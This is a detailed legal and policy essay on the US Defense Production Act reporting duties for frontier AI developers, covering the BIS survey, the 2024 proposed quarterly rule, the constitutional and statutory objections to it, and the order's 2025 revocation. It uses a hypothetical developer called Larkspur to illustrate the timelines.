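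Secretary Raimondo had spoken about the plan at an event held by Stanford University's Hoover Institution. According to the law firm Akin Gump's client note *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), she said the administration was preparing to use the Act to make technology companies tell the government when they trained a model with a significant amount of computing power. The companies would also have to describe their safety testing.

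Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, described the requirement as if companies had to pass a test. He told Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public" and that the president had been clear that "companies need to meet that bar". Boak also reported that the companies had committed to a set of categories for the safety tests, but that the tests had no common standard yet. A developer could therefore report its own test results to the government, but there was no agreed score that meant "safe".

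The public knows very little about the answers. In its September notice, BIS said it had collected information through the survey and referred to companies that had completed it, so at least some replied. BIS did not name the recipients, say how many there were or whether any had refused, or describe what it had learned. Section 705's confidentiality rule explains much of this silence. The main evidence that the survey worked is BIS's own account, and outsiders cannot check whether the replies were thorough.

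Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary who signed the September proposal, had described the bureau's surveys in general terms to senators that July. She called them "highly confidential and bespoke" and said that they informed the government's use of export controls, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Advancing National Security Through Export Controls, Investment Security* (2026). A developer answering the AI survey would have been sending details of its training and security to the same office that licensed sensitive exports.

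The AI survey also fit poorly with the usual practice of the Bureau of Industry and Security. In its standard explanation to survey recipients, the bureau promises that individual responses will not affect eligibility for government funding and that it will use forecasts only for aggregate statistics. Aggregates make sense for a survey of hundreds of machine shops, but with a handful of AI developers, the government would mostly want to know what each one was building.

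### The September 2024 proposal

The order called for information on an ongoing basis, which a single survey could not provide. On 11 September 2024 BIS proposed adding a section to its industry-survey regulations that would require quarterly reports, and gave the public 30 days to comment. BIS never finalized the rule, but the proposal is the most detailed account of how the Act could have supplied the government with regular information about AI.

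The duty applied to any "covered U.S. person", which included citizens, permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and organizations formed under American law, including their foreign branches. BIS said a "company" could be an academic institution or a research center. A covered person had to notify BIS by email if it was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or was acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. Notices were due on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January.

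If Larkspur decides in March to start a run of 2 × 10^26 operations in August, it must notify BIS by 15 April. If BIS sends its questions on 25 April, Larkspur has 30 days to answer them. If BIS finds the answers incomplete, Larkspur has 14 days from that notice to revise them, and another 14 if they are still incomplete. It has seven days to respond to any request to clarify an answer, though it can ask for more time. Once it has no more large runs or clusters to report, it must confirm this in each of the next seven quarters before it can stop reporting.

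BIS's questions had to cover the order's three subjects, but the proposal added "other information" about a model's safety and reliability, or about activities or risks that raised national security concerns. In its notice, BIS presented this addition as a requirement of section 4.2(a)(i) of the order, but the order's text lists only the three subjects. The addition would have let BIS ask about almost any hazard a company had noticed, including hazards outside the red-team results. The proposal also said that the questions "may not be limited to" the listed subjects.

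The proposal changed some thresholds as well.

| | Interim terms in the order | BIS's proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations in training | A training run of more than 10^26 operations |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster speed | Theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20, "without sparsity" |
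| Cluster network | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Cluster location | All machines in one data center | No such condition |
| Timing | "On an ongoing basis" | Quarterly notices, then answers within 30 days |

Raising the network speed in the cluster definition excluded slower clusters, while dropping the single-site condition could bring in machines spread over several buildings if the connections between them were fast enough. Some chips can skip calculations that involve zeros, and their makers can advertise a higher speed on that basis. The words "without sparsity" exclude this shortcut, because BIS did not want a cluster's owner to have to report merely because of an advertised figure.

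Much of the arithmetic in training consists of multiplying two numbers and adding a third, which engineers sometimes count as one operation. In a technical note, BIS said to count it as two, in line with industry convention. A company that counted each multiply-and-add as one would therefore reach the threshold when its own tally was 5 × 10^25.

The change from "any model" to a "training run" created an ambiguity. Suppose Larkspur used 7 × 10^25 operations to train a model on general text and another 5 × 10^25 to refine it. Under the order's wording, the model had passed the threshold. Under the proposal, Larkspur could argue that it had conducted two runs, each below the threshold. BIS could reply that its definition of training covered "any process" by which a model learns, including refinement with human feedback. But the definition did not specify whether to add the stages together, an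 omission that would have mattered more as developers used more computing for the later stages.

### BIS's reasons and estimates

BIS had to explain why a power it normally used to study the defense industry covered these reporting duties. It said that makers of aircraft, tanks, missile launchers, satellites and security software were already using AI to improve their products. Dual-use foundation models could improve these products further, so the government needed to know who was developing such models in order to be ready to make them available to defense manufacturers. BIS wanted test results because an unreliable model in military equipment could cause deaths, and information about security because an enemy might disable or manipulate a model the armed forces relied on.

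BIS's remaining reason was that foreign adversaries or non-state groups might use the models to develop weapons, and the defense industry had to prepare for it. Of BIS's reasons, this is the furthest from an ordinary industry study. Results on whether a chatbot helps a novice make a biological weapon are little help to officials in judging whether a tank maker can buy a dependable model, but they do help in deciding what defenses to pay for, which is the use BIS described.

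BIS estimated that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters at the time, all of them well-resourced technology companies. The lower bound of zero is strange, since BIS had been collecting survey answers since January, but it may reflect caution about revealing those answers. Citing Epoch's April study, BIS noted that all or virtually all models in use fell below the order's lowest computing threshold. It expected more companies to qualify as the technology spread, though it could raise the thresholds to limit the number.

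BIS estimated that the new respondents would together spend 5,000 hours a year on reporting. With 15 companies, that would be about 333 hours each, or two weeks of one person's work every quarter. With five, it would be 1,000 hours each. BIS did not show how it reached the total, and answering detailed questions about unreleased models would probably take the time of senior engineers and lawyers. Even a figure several times higher would be small for companies that can afford to train models on this scale.

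### The public comments

Commenters criticized the proposal for opposite reasons. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), which campaigns for limited government, asked BIS to withdraw it, calling the rule an abuse of a Korean War statute. The foundation said the rule would burden developers, threaten proprietary business information, and possibly stifle innovation.

The complaint about burden is hard to reconcile with BIS's estimate, unless that estimate was badly wrong. The concern about proprietary information is better founded. BIS itself called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it, more than seven months after sending out a mandatory survey on the same subjects. A single office would have held descriptions of how every leading American developer protected its model weights, and a spy who got into those files would have learned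 which company to attack and how.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, recommended that BIS expand the quarterly reports to give a more valid picture of red-team results and safety practices (Chaudhry 2024, *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*). It also wanted a confidential channel through which workers at the covered companies could pass on information vital to national defense, and a registry of chips to track large collections of computing hardware.

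These suggestions addressed weaknesses in the scheme. BIS would have depended on what each company chose to test and how candidly it described the results, and a worker's report might be the only way to learn that a company had left something out. A chip registry would have let officials check for undeclared clusters. It would also have widened the scheme from at most 15 companies to everyone who bought chips in quantity, which would have made the objections about burden much stronger.

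### Disclosure without a power to stop a release

The proposed rule set no minimum score for models on red-team tests and no minimum protection for model weights, although the Bureau of Industry and Security said when it announced the proposal that the information would be vital for ensuring that AI technologies met "stringent standards for safety and reliability". NIST's planned guidance would have shaped how companies ran and reported tests, but section 4.2 did not make it a standard that models had to pass. A company that truthfully told BIS that its new model could help a novice build a biological weapon would have fully met its reporting duty.

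Neither the order nor the proposal required developers to get permission or wait for a reply before releasing a model. BIS could ask more questions, but these provisions gave it no power to order a delay or require changes.

Under the quarterly timetable, BIS could even have received safety results after a model's release. Suppose Larkspur files its notice on 15 April with no large runs planned. On 20 April it decides to begin one, which starts on 1 May on the cluster from the earlier example, running at a third of full speed. The run finishes on 5 June, and Larkspur spends a month on tests and releases the model to the public on 10 July. Its next notice is due on 15 July. BIS would then send its questions, and Larkspur would have 30 days to answer, so the government could receive the safety results in mid-August, about a month after the release.

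Most developers plan their largest runs further ahead than this, so BIS would usually have had some warning. Officials alarmed by a report could have warned other agencies, asked the company to hold back, or looked for authority in another law. The company could still have gone ahead with the release in the meantime.

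## The legal objections to the reporting duties, and the replies

Opponents argued that the president had no power to impose the reporting duties, even though the duties could not stop Larkspur from releasing a model. Their campaign became public in January 2024, days before Commerce's first deadline. Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden’s AI order* reported that technology lobbyists, Republican lawmakers and conservative activists were trying to undo Biden's use of the Act to get information about advanced AI projects. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who was drafting AI legislation with the Democratic majority leader, said that there was no national emergency on AI and that regulating it was "not necessarily what the Defense Production Act was made for".

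In February the attorney general of Utah filed a critical comment with NIST on behalf of 20 states. In March a House Oversight subcommittee held a hearing titled "White House Overreach on AI". Donald Trump, campaigning for a second term, promised to repeal the order.

Lawyers who studied the question were less hostile. In July 2024, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues at the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organization, surveyed the laws that the government might use to track or license advanced AI in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*. They listed the Act first among five "particularly promising" options, which also included export controls and conditions on federal funding. "Promising" referred to how useful a law might be. They did not estimate the chance that any of these uses would survive in court, which would depend on the details, and they thought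 that a full licensing system would need a new statute.

### Whether safety reports serve the Act

An executive order can bind a private company only if the Constitution or a statute authorizes it, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in a November 2023 client alert, *The AI Executive Order*. The Supreme Court applied that rule in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) when it ruled against President Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War. Biden based the reporting duties on the Act, so they were lawful only if section 705 covered them.

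Mehra (2025) made the fullest published case that it did not, in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University. Mehra, a law student at Yale, accepted that the section's language gives the president wide discretion to require reports. But he can require them only for "the enforcement or the administration" of the Act, which she read as a law about supplying national defense. Truman used the Act to put defense contracts first, and Ford used it to speed up the Trans-Alaska Pipeline. AI was not scarce, she wrote, since the market had produced more than $214 billion in revenue in the year after the order. She thought the reports would mostly help officials write future regulations.

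The National Taxpayers Union (NTU), which campaigns for lower taxes and smaller government, argued in *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* that AI had far less to do with national defense than missile parts, ventilators or even infant formula. It said that nobody knew whether the most advanced models could help with biological weapons or hacking, and that a $5 million prize was still on offer for a model that could match a gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Olympiad example is now dated, because Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025.

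The government's best reply is that Congress amended section 705 in 2003 to let the president collect information for studies of whether the industrial base can support national defense. The Act defines the domestic industrial base to include sources that could reasonably be expected to supply national defense, as well as those that already do. Larkspur has never sold to the Pentagon, but officials could reasonably expect a leading AI developer to be able to supply it. Mehra's historical examples do not help her much here, because they are uses of the Act's supply powers, and BIS had been running surveys under section 705 for decades.

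A study of capabilities is still quite different from a report on dangers. Bullock and colleagues tried to connect the two by arguing that safety testing is as much a part of sophisticated manufacturing as injection molding. They also pointed to BIS's 2018 study of the C-17 transport aircraft, which included more than ten pages on what companies in the aircraft's supply chain paid for physical security and cybersecurity. The C-17 study is a good precedent for asking Larkspur how it guards its weights. It is a weaker precedent for asking whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen, because that question concerns the danger a commercial product poses to others, and the C-17 questions were about protecting a military product.

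The government can also argue from the definition of national defense, which includes emergency preparedness. Morrison Foerster noted that this covers activities that prepare for "a hazard" to the civilian population. Mehra herself read this part of the definition to include deliberate attacks, citing its reference to "monitoring for specific dangers of special weapons". A report that a model makes biological weapons easier to build seems to fit that phrase fairly well. But the government would have to say which preparedness program the reports serve.

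Mehra also argued that the order's concerns were too vague, quoting its language on discrimination, labeling and the displacement of workers. Those passages come from the order's opening statements of purpose and policy. Section 4.2 dealt with weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade human control, so this part of her argument mostly does not apply to the reporting duties.

She proposed that courts ask whether there is a concrete "nexus" between the reports and the Act's purposes. She took the test from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), in which the federal appeals court in Washington struck down President Clinton's order against contractors that permanently replaced striking workers. But the court did so because the order conflicted with federal labor law. The nexus test came from an earlier case, *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979), in which the same court upheld President Carter's wage and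 price standards for contractors on the fairly indirect theory that they would save the government money. A court that applied the test that leniently would probably have accepted BIS's explanation that makers of military equipment were already building AI into their products.

Mehra's standard is much stricter than past practice. She thought that Trump exceeded the Act by using it to keep meatpacking plants open, and that Biden exceeded it by using it for baby formula. Yet she would have let a president require developers to evaluate and train their models to counter hostile uses of AI. Section 4.2 did not require developers to run any tests, and section 705 does not mention training a product differently.

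Judges would have decided the meaning of section 705 for themselves, because the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in June 2024 that courts should stop deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Courts should still respect discretion that Congress has plainly granted. Section 705 grants discretion over what information is "necessary or appropriate", which helps the government once it has shown that a demand serves the Act. The section also mentions enforcing "regulations or orders", but the government could not show that a demand serves the Act by arguing that the reports help to enforce the reporting rule. That argument would let the president demand any information by first issuing a rule that required it.

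The critics were wrong that the Act deals only with production, but they had a serious argument that it does not cover every safety question. The reporting duties as a whole probably fit the statute, though the duty to report test results on weapons and loss of control has the weakest legal basis.

### The major questions doctrine

Under the major questions doctrine, the Supreme Court expects clear authorization from Congress, and not just a plausible reading of a statute, when the executive branch claims a power of vast economic or political significance. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) the Court held that a power to "waive or modify" rules for student aid did not let the education secretary cancel $430 billion in debt. In *National Federation of Independent Business v. OSHA* (2022) it held that a law on workplace safety did not support a vaccine mandate covering 84 million people.

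Mehra argued that courts might treat the reporting duties in the same way. She gave no figure for their cost, but expected developers to spend heavily on staff and compliance systems and to delay product releases. She also cited the 694 AI bills introduced in 45 states in 2024, 80 of which became law, as evidence that AI was politically important and that Congress had yet to settle the matter.

The cost argument is weak. BIS expected the companies to spend 5,000 hours a year on reporting. At $1,000 an hour, a high rate even for a good lawyer, that comes to $5 million:

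5,000 hours × $1,000 = $5 million, and $430 billion ÷ $5 million = 86,000.

Even if BIS had underestimated the burden by a factor of a hundred, it would still be only a little over a thousandth of the sum in the student-debt case. The proposal also did not require companies to delay a release, which was the larger burden Mehra feared.

The argument from breadth is better. A court would consider how much power the government's reading would give a president, as well as how much Biden had used. If the armed forces' possible interest in a product were enough to justify permanent reports on its dangers, a president could demand the same reports from makers of cars, phones and medicines. The government would need to limit the power to products that matter to the industrial base in some particular way. That is easier to show for the most capable AI models than for phones, but the duties could not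 then rest on general concern about safety.

The major questions doctrine looked different after the Supreme Court decided *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* on 20 February 2026. President Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to impose tariffs on most of the world. Six justices held that the statute did not authorize the tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts relied partly on the doctrine, but only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part of his opinion. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought ordinary interpretation was enough, and three justices dissented.

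The reasoning that all six justices in the majority shared favors a reporting duty. The emergency statute lists nine things that the president may do to foreign transactions, from "investigate" to "prohibit", and taxing them is not on the list. The majority refused to find so large a power in the word "regulate". Section 705, however, expressly grants the power BIS wanted to use, letting the president "require such reports" from "any person".

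The same reasoning would weaken any attempt to use section 705 to get more than information. NTU had warned of a "backdoor licensing regime", but section 705 contains nothing about approving or delaying a product. Bullock and colleagues described a route to partial licensing under Title I, in which the government would allocate scarce chips only to developers that met BIS's requirements. They called this an unprecedentedly aggressive use and thought it unlikely. It looks even less likely after the tariff decision, because the government would have to argue that a clause letting the president allocate materials on whatever conditions he thinks appropriate also authorizes a licensing system.

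Roberts also rejected the idea that courts should read emergency statutes more generously. Only two justices joined him on this, but a majority had held the same in the student-debt case, so the government could not expect much from arguing that the Act deserves a broad reading because it is a defense law. He was more cautious about foreign affairs, refusing an exception for tariffs, which the Constitution assigns to Congress, but leaving open whether other powers might be different. The dissenters would have recognized an exception. Mehra had suggested that Trump could save the reporting duties by reframing them as protection against foreign adversaries. That argument remains reasonable, though it would be stronger for information about attempts to steal model weights than about what a chatbot tells an American user.

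Finally, Roberts gave weight to the absence of any president in half a century who had used the emergency statute for tariffs. BIS had often used section 705 for surveys, including the 1994 study of AI, but the order's requirement to report "on an ongoing basis" had no precedent.

### A permanent duty under a temporary law

Senator Rounds's complaint that there was no emergency fails as a legal argument. Section 705 does not require one, as Bullock and colleagues pointed out, and another part of the Act refers to meeting defense needs "during peacetime". The Pentagon rates about 300,000 contracts a year without anyone declaring an emergency.

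Bullock and colleagues were more troubled by the word "ongoing". They wrote that past surveys had been snapshots of an industry, while the order appeared to create something semipermanent. They also cited President George H. W. Bush's 1992 warning about collecting such data in peacetime, and thought the order raised "potentially troubling issues" of executive overreach. Two months later BIS proposed quarterly notices, a further departure from the earlier surveys.

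The text of section 705 supports the government here. Congress let the president act "by regulation" and require "the keeping of such records", and both phrases suggest lasting duties. Occasional surveys would also be of little use for AI, since a developer could start and finish a large training run between two of them. The duty would end soon after the Act lapsed, and the Act expires unless Congress renews it. A company that objected to the reports could raise this with Congress at each renewal, every few years or, at the recent pace of extensions, every few months.

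The requirement that a "competent authority" define the scope and purpose of each inquiry is a greater obstacle. It is easy to satisfy for a single questionnaire, but a standing rule with a catch-all for "other information", as BIS proposed, comes close to leaving the scope undefined. BIS could have fixed this by naming the additional subjects. Officials must also make sure that no other agency already has adequate data, and a company could reasonably ask them to check again as other agencies began to collect their own information about AI.

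Critics sometimes treat the Act's exemption from ordinary rulemaking procedure as a further sign of wartime power. Section 709, in the U.S. Code's *Public participation in rulemaking*, does exempt the Act's regulations from the main procedural sections of the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law that governs how federal agencies make rules. But it puts similar requirements in their place:

- The agency must publish the regulation and give the public at least 30 days to comment.
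- It must consider all the comments and publish written responses with the final rule.
- It may skip the comment period at first only for a temporary rule, after finding that "urgent and compelling circumstances" make the usual steps impracticable. It must then explain the finding and take comments before the rule becomes final.

Companies had less protection before 1992. At that time, the agency had to state that it had consulted industry or that consultation was impracticable, and a rule remained valid even if a court later found the statement false. The exemption also does not affect the Administrative Procedure Act's separate sections on judicial review, so Larkspur could still have asked a court to set aside a final rule as arbitrary or beyond the agency's authority.

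BIS followed section 709 in September 2024, when it gave the public the minimum 30 days to comment on its proposed rule. The January survey is easier to attack. BIS sent it to selected companies without publishing the questions or taking comments, and by July, Bullock and colleagues could find no public account of the requirements beyond the order itself and some remarks by officials. The government would say that the survey was not a new regulation, because it was a demand to particular companies under rules BIS had already adopted, which is how BIS had long run its surveys. A company would reply that anyone who crossed the threshold had to report, and that a general duty is a regulation whatever the agency calls it. This argument would have grown stronger the longer BIS relied on the survey without finishing the rule.

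### Compelled reports and the First Amendment

Baker had expected companies to raise a free-speech argument, but neither Mehra nor NTU made one. Such an argument would begin with *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), in which the Supreme Court held that a state could not make schoolchildren salute the flag. The Court has applied this rule against compelled speech to facts as well as beliefs. Larkspur would argue that the government was forcing it, under threat of prosecution, to describe how dangerous its own product might be.

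The leading cases on business disclosure mostly concern statements to the public. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) the Supreme Court let Ohio require a lawyer who advertised no-fee representation to mention that losing clients might owe costs. Governments can generally require such "purely factual and uncontroversial" statements if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. When the required statement carries a moral judgment, the government tends to lose. In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015) the federal appeals court in Washington struck down a requirement that companies describe some products as not found to be free of minerals that financed war in central Africa.

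A company that reports confidentially to an agency is not forced to say anything to its customers. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court held that North Carolina could not make professional fundraisers tell potential donors what share of past gifts had reached the charities. But the Court remarked that the state could publish the financial forms that fundraisers already had to file, so it evidently saw no comparable problem with requiring the filing.

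An even closer case is *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011). The law requires large investment managers to report their holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission every quarter. One manager objected that this forced it to reveal trade secrets and violated its freedom of speech. The appeals court in Washington upheld the duty to report, noting that the Commission was the only audience. It declined to rule on publication because the Commission had not yet decided whether to keep the manager's holdings confidential. BIS's quarterly reports looked much the same in form.

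Confidentiality does not always save a reporting rule, however. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities give the state's attorney general the names of their major donors. The state had promised to keep the names secret, but it had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 of the lists online, and it hardly used them in its investigations. Three years later, the same foundation asked BIS to withdraw its AI rule. The decision does not transfer easily to developers, because the justices were protecting donors who might face harassment for supporting a cause, and a list of Larkspur's training runs does not expose anyone's political associations. But the case does show that judges will ask whether the government needs the information it collects and can keep it safe.

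In August 2024, less than a month before BIS published its proposal, the federal appeals court for the western states extended that reasoning in *NetChoice v. Bonta*. Another California law required online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content and to give the assessments to the state on request. The state stressed that the reports were confidential, but the court said the First Amendment could apply anyway. It blocked the requirement because the requirement made companies give opinions about which lawful content was harmful.

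This is the most useful case for a developer, but it would not help Larkspur withhold how many operations it used in training or who holds its weights, since those are facts the company knows or can look up. The order's original request for test results was also largely factual, because it covered tests the company had already run and the measures it had taken in response. If Larkspur's testers asked the model 200 questions about pathogens and it gave useful answers to 12, the report would contain those numbers. A question such as "What national security risks does this model pose?" would call for an opinion, and BIS's proposed language on other risks would have allowed the agency to ask it. Even then, a court might distinguish opinions about weapons from opinions about what children should read. A developer could go further and claim that the model itself is protected expression, which is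 a separate dispute.

I think the free-speech objection would have failed against most of the duties. It had a fair chance against open-ended requests for a company's views, and it would have been much stronger if BIS had planned to publish the answers.

### Searches and trade secrets

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses against unreasonable searches, but it gives them little protection against a well-defined demand for reports. In the main precedent, *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Supreme Court upheld a Federal Trade Commission order requiring salt producers to file reports showing that they were obeying an earlier decree. The Court said that an agency's demand is reasonable if the agency has authority to make it, the demand is not too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant. It added that the agency could seek the reports even out of "official curiosity"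 about whether companies were obeying the law.

The government can also require regular reports. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Court upheld rules that made banks tell the Treasury about large cash transactions whenever they occurred. Like the banks, Larkspur would be reporting on its own business. Its best argument would again be that the catch-all questions are too indefinite.

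Physical inspection would raise more difficulty. Section 705 lets the president inspect "premises or property", but in *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978) the Court held that workplace safety inspectors generally needed a warrant if the owner refused entry. Neither the order nor the proposed rule provided for inspections of data centers, so the issue did not arise. Individual employees also have a right against self-incrimination that companies lack. Section 705 once gave immunity from prosecution to people who had to testify after claiming that right, according to the notes in the U.S. Code, but Congress removed the provision in 1970 in a law that set up a general system of immunity for federal witnesses.

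NTU called the duties a violation of developers' privacy and property rights, and warned of risks to sensitive data. Trade secrets are property, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) the Supreme Court held that the government might owe compensation if it disclosed or used data that a pesticide maker had submitted under a promise of confidentiality. The Court did not bar the government from collecting the data, and the usual remedy was compensation afterward.

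Section 705 makes a weaker promise of confidentiality than the one in *Monsanto*, because the president can release the information if he decides that national defense requires it. The government would say that a company reporting under such a rule cannot expect absolute secrecy. Larkspur could answer that Monsanto accepted conditions in exchange for a license to sell pesticides, while Larkspur asked the government for nothing. A court has good reason to accept that answer if the president publishes Larkspur's secrets, but the answer would not excuse Larkspur from filing.

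It is less clear whether BIS could pass a developer's report to another agency. From 1953 to 1992, a paragraph in section 705 barred officials from giving information collected under price controls to most other federal agencies or to the public. Congress deleted that paragraph, and the remaining text provides only that confidential information may not be "published or disclosed". A developer negotiating a contract with the Pentagon might care a great deal whether the Pentagon could read its test results.

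Theft was the more practical danger. In 2023 hackers whom American investigators linked to China broke into the email account of Commerce Secretary Raimondo, the official in charge of collecting the AI reports. A company can sue if an official publishes its secrets, but it would find it much harder to win compensation for theft by a foreign intelligence service. Commenters were right to raise this risk, which was a good reason for BIS to collect less information and store it carefully. The risk was a weak ground for asking a judge to cancel the duties, although the leaked donor lists in California suggest that a record of carelessness could have counted against the government.

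### What a court might have done

No court appears to have ruled on the reporting duties before Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Bullock and colleagues knew of no lawsuit in July 2024. The states and advocacy groups that objected most did not have to file reports, so they would probably have struggled to show the direct injury that federal courts require. The companies that did have to file probably had less reason to sue. Many leading developers had already agreed to make some voluntary disclosures, as Morrison Foerster noted, and BIS decided whether they could export sensitive technology. The quarterly rule never became final, so nobody could challenge it in court.

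The lack of a ruling helped later officials slightly. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, argued in Lawfare in February 2026 that Biden's order made it harder for a developer to claim that the Act does not apply to AI at all. But companies answering a survey without suing is weak evidence that the survey was lawful.

A judge could have upheld some of the duties and struck down others. The reports on computing clusters looked safest because they were purely factual, resembled the old surveys of machine tools, and showed officials the country's productive capacity. The duty to report that a training run had passed 10^26 operations looked nearly as safe. The C-17 study was a precedent for asking who held the model weights and how the company protected them, but those questions concerned the secrets whose loss would hurt a developer most.

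The requirement to report test results was more open to legal challenge. The government could easily defend asking whether a model was reliable, since unreliable software is a problem for any military buyer. Asking for results on biological weapons and on models copying themselves was harder to defend, because it depended on a broader view of what an industrial base study, or emergency preparedness, can include. I think the government would probably still have won on those, given the discretion in section 705 and courts' usual deference on national defense, but it could have lost before a judge who shared Mehra's view of the Act.

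BIS's catch-all for "other information" was the weakest part of its proposed rule. It went beyond the three subjects in the order, invited opinions as well as facts, and was hard to reconcile with the requirement to define an inquiry before starting it. BIS could have dropped it from the final rule and kept almost everything the order called for.

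## 2025: revocation of the order and a lapse in the Act

President Trump ended the reporting duties on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, by revoking President Biden's AI order. Executive Order 14148 cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda in total, according to the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*.

The White House revoked the order through *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which gave no reason specific to AI. It accused the previous administration of "deeply unpopular, inflationary, illegal, and radical practices" and then turned to diversity programs, the border and climate policy.

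Trump gave his reasons for the AI decision three days later in Executive Order 14179. The order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), described Biden's policies as "barriers to American AI innovation" and called for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The complaint about ideology fits the parts of Biden's order on equity and civil rights much better than the reporting duties in section 4.2. Executive Order 14179 mentioned neither the Defense Production Act nor the reports. By December, Trump was calling Biden's order an "attempt to paralyze this industry" in another order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). That is a strange description of the reports, which would have been a small burden for developers, though Biden's order had many other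 parts.

The revocation kept a campaign promise from the 2024 Republican platform, which had called Biden's order dangerous and said it hindered innovation. It also gave the Americans for Prosperity Foundation and the National Taxpayers Union what they had wanted, before ongoing reporting could become an established practice that a later president might extend to other industries.

The revocation ended the main federal requirement that developers tell the government about their frontier models, a setback for people who wanted it to know more. The Future of Life Institute had been asking for broader reports only months before. It is hard to say how much the government lost in practice, because BIS had kept developers' answers confidential. Trump did not adopt Mehra's suggestion to recast the reporting duties as protection against foreign adversaries.

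### What the revocation changed and what it left alone

The revocation removed the instruction to the Secretary of Commerce and the interim thresholds, which existed only in the order. A developer that began a training run of 10^26 operations on 21 January had no standing duty to tell anyone. Less than a month later, xAI released Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI confidently puts above 10^26 operations.

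The revocation did not change section 705, the 2012 order that delegates the Act's powers, or BIS's rules for industry surveys. Executive Order 14148 states that it does not impair the authority the law gives to departments. Commerce could therefore have sent developers a new survey the next day. A later president could restore the whole scheme by executive order, without Congress, as long as the Act was in force.

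Executive Order 14179 directed the president's advisers on science, AI and national security to review all agency actions taken under Biden's order and identify any that obstructed American dominance in AI. Agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose doing so. If they could not do this immediately, they had to grant "all available exemptions" in the meantime. The January 2024 survey was clearly subject to this review, but officials do not seem to have announced any decision about it.

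The proposed rule on quarterly reports also ended quietly. BIS never made it final and does not appear to have published a formal withdrawal. In May 2025, by contrast, BIS announced that it was rescinding a rule on exports of advanced chips, two days before companies had to start complying (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). BIS had already issued the chip rule, so it had to act to stop it, whereas the reporting proposal bound nobody and could be dropped by doing nothing. If a later administration wanted to revive the proposal, BIS would probably need a new notice and new comments, since the old one relied on a revoked order and described the industry as it was in 2024.

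The cloud rules had a separate legal basis, the 2015 emergency over cyberattacks, which also survived. In March 2025 the White House told the Speaker that the emergency "remains in effect", although Biden's AI order, which had amended the emergency order, had been revoked. A president could still use the emergency to make cloud companies report on foreign customers, but Commerce no longer had Biden's instruction to ask about the training of large models.

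Neither of Trump's orders mentions the answers developers had already given. No public account says whether BIS kept them, used them or passed them to another agency. Section 705 does not require officials to return information, and federal records law generally stops them from simply destroying it. The section's confidentiality rule continued to apply, because it covers anything "obtained under this section", whether or not the order behind the request is still in force. Larkspur's 2024 answers would therefore have stayed in government files, still confidential but increasingly out of date.

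### Testing by agreement

Without the reports, the government relied mainly on what developers chose to show it. The US AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department's testing center within NIST, had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. In June 2025 the department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to make voluntary agreements with developers and to test for capabilities that could threaten national security.

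The agreements let NIST receive major new models from the two companies "prior to and following their public release", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This improved on Biden's reporting duties in one respect, because the center's staff could examine a model directly and ask questions the company had not thought of, whereas BIS had asked only for the results of tests that a company had run itself. Government testers may also know things about weapons and hacking that a company cannot, which gives a developer a reason to want their help.

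The agreements were much narrower in other respects. They did not cover every frontier developer or provide for informing the public about the testing. NIST's description of them covered access to models and joint research, but not the duties in Biden's order to report planned training runs, the location of computing clusters and the protection of model weights.

Larkspur could decline to sign without giving a reason and still release its next model. If a company signed and later became less forthcoming, the government could not enforce the agreement with a fine or subpoena. The center could still test a model after release, by paying for access like any customer or by downloading the weights if the developer had published them. It tested models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek after release in September 2025. These tests gave it no information about models still in training.

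States began to fill part of the gap. In September 2025 California passed a law requiring large frontier developers, including Larkspur, to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. But in December Trump ordered his administration to challenge state AI laws that it considered too burdensome.

### The lapse of October and November 2025

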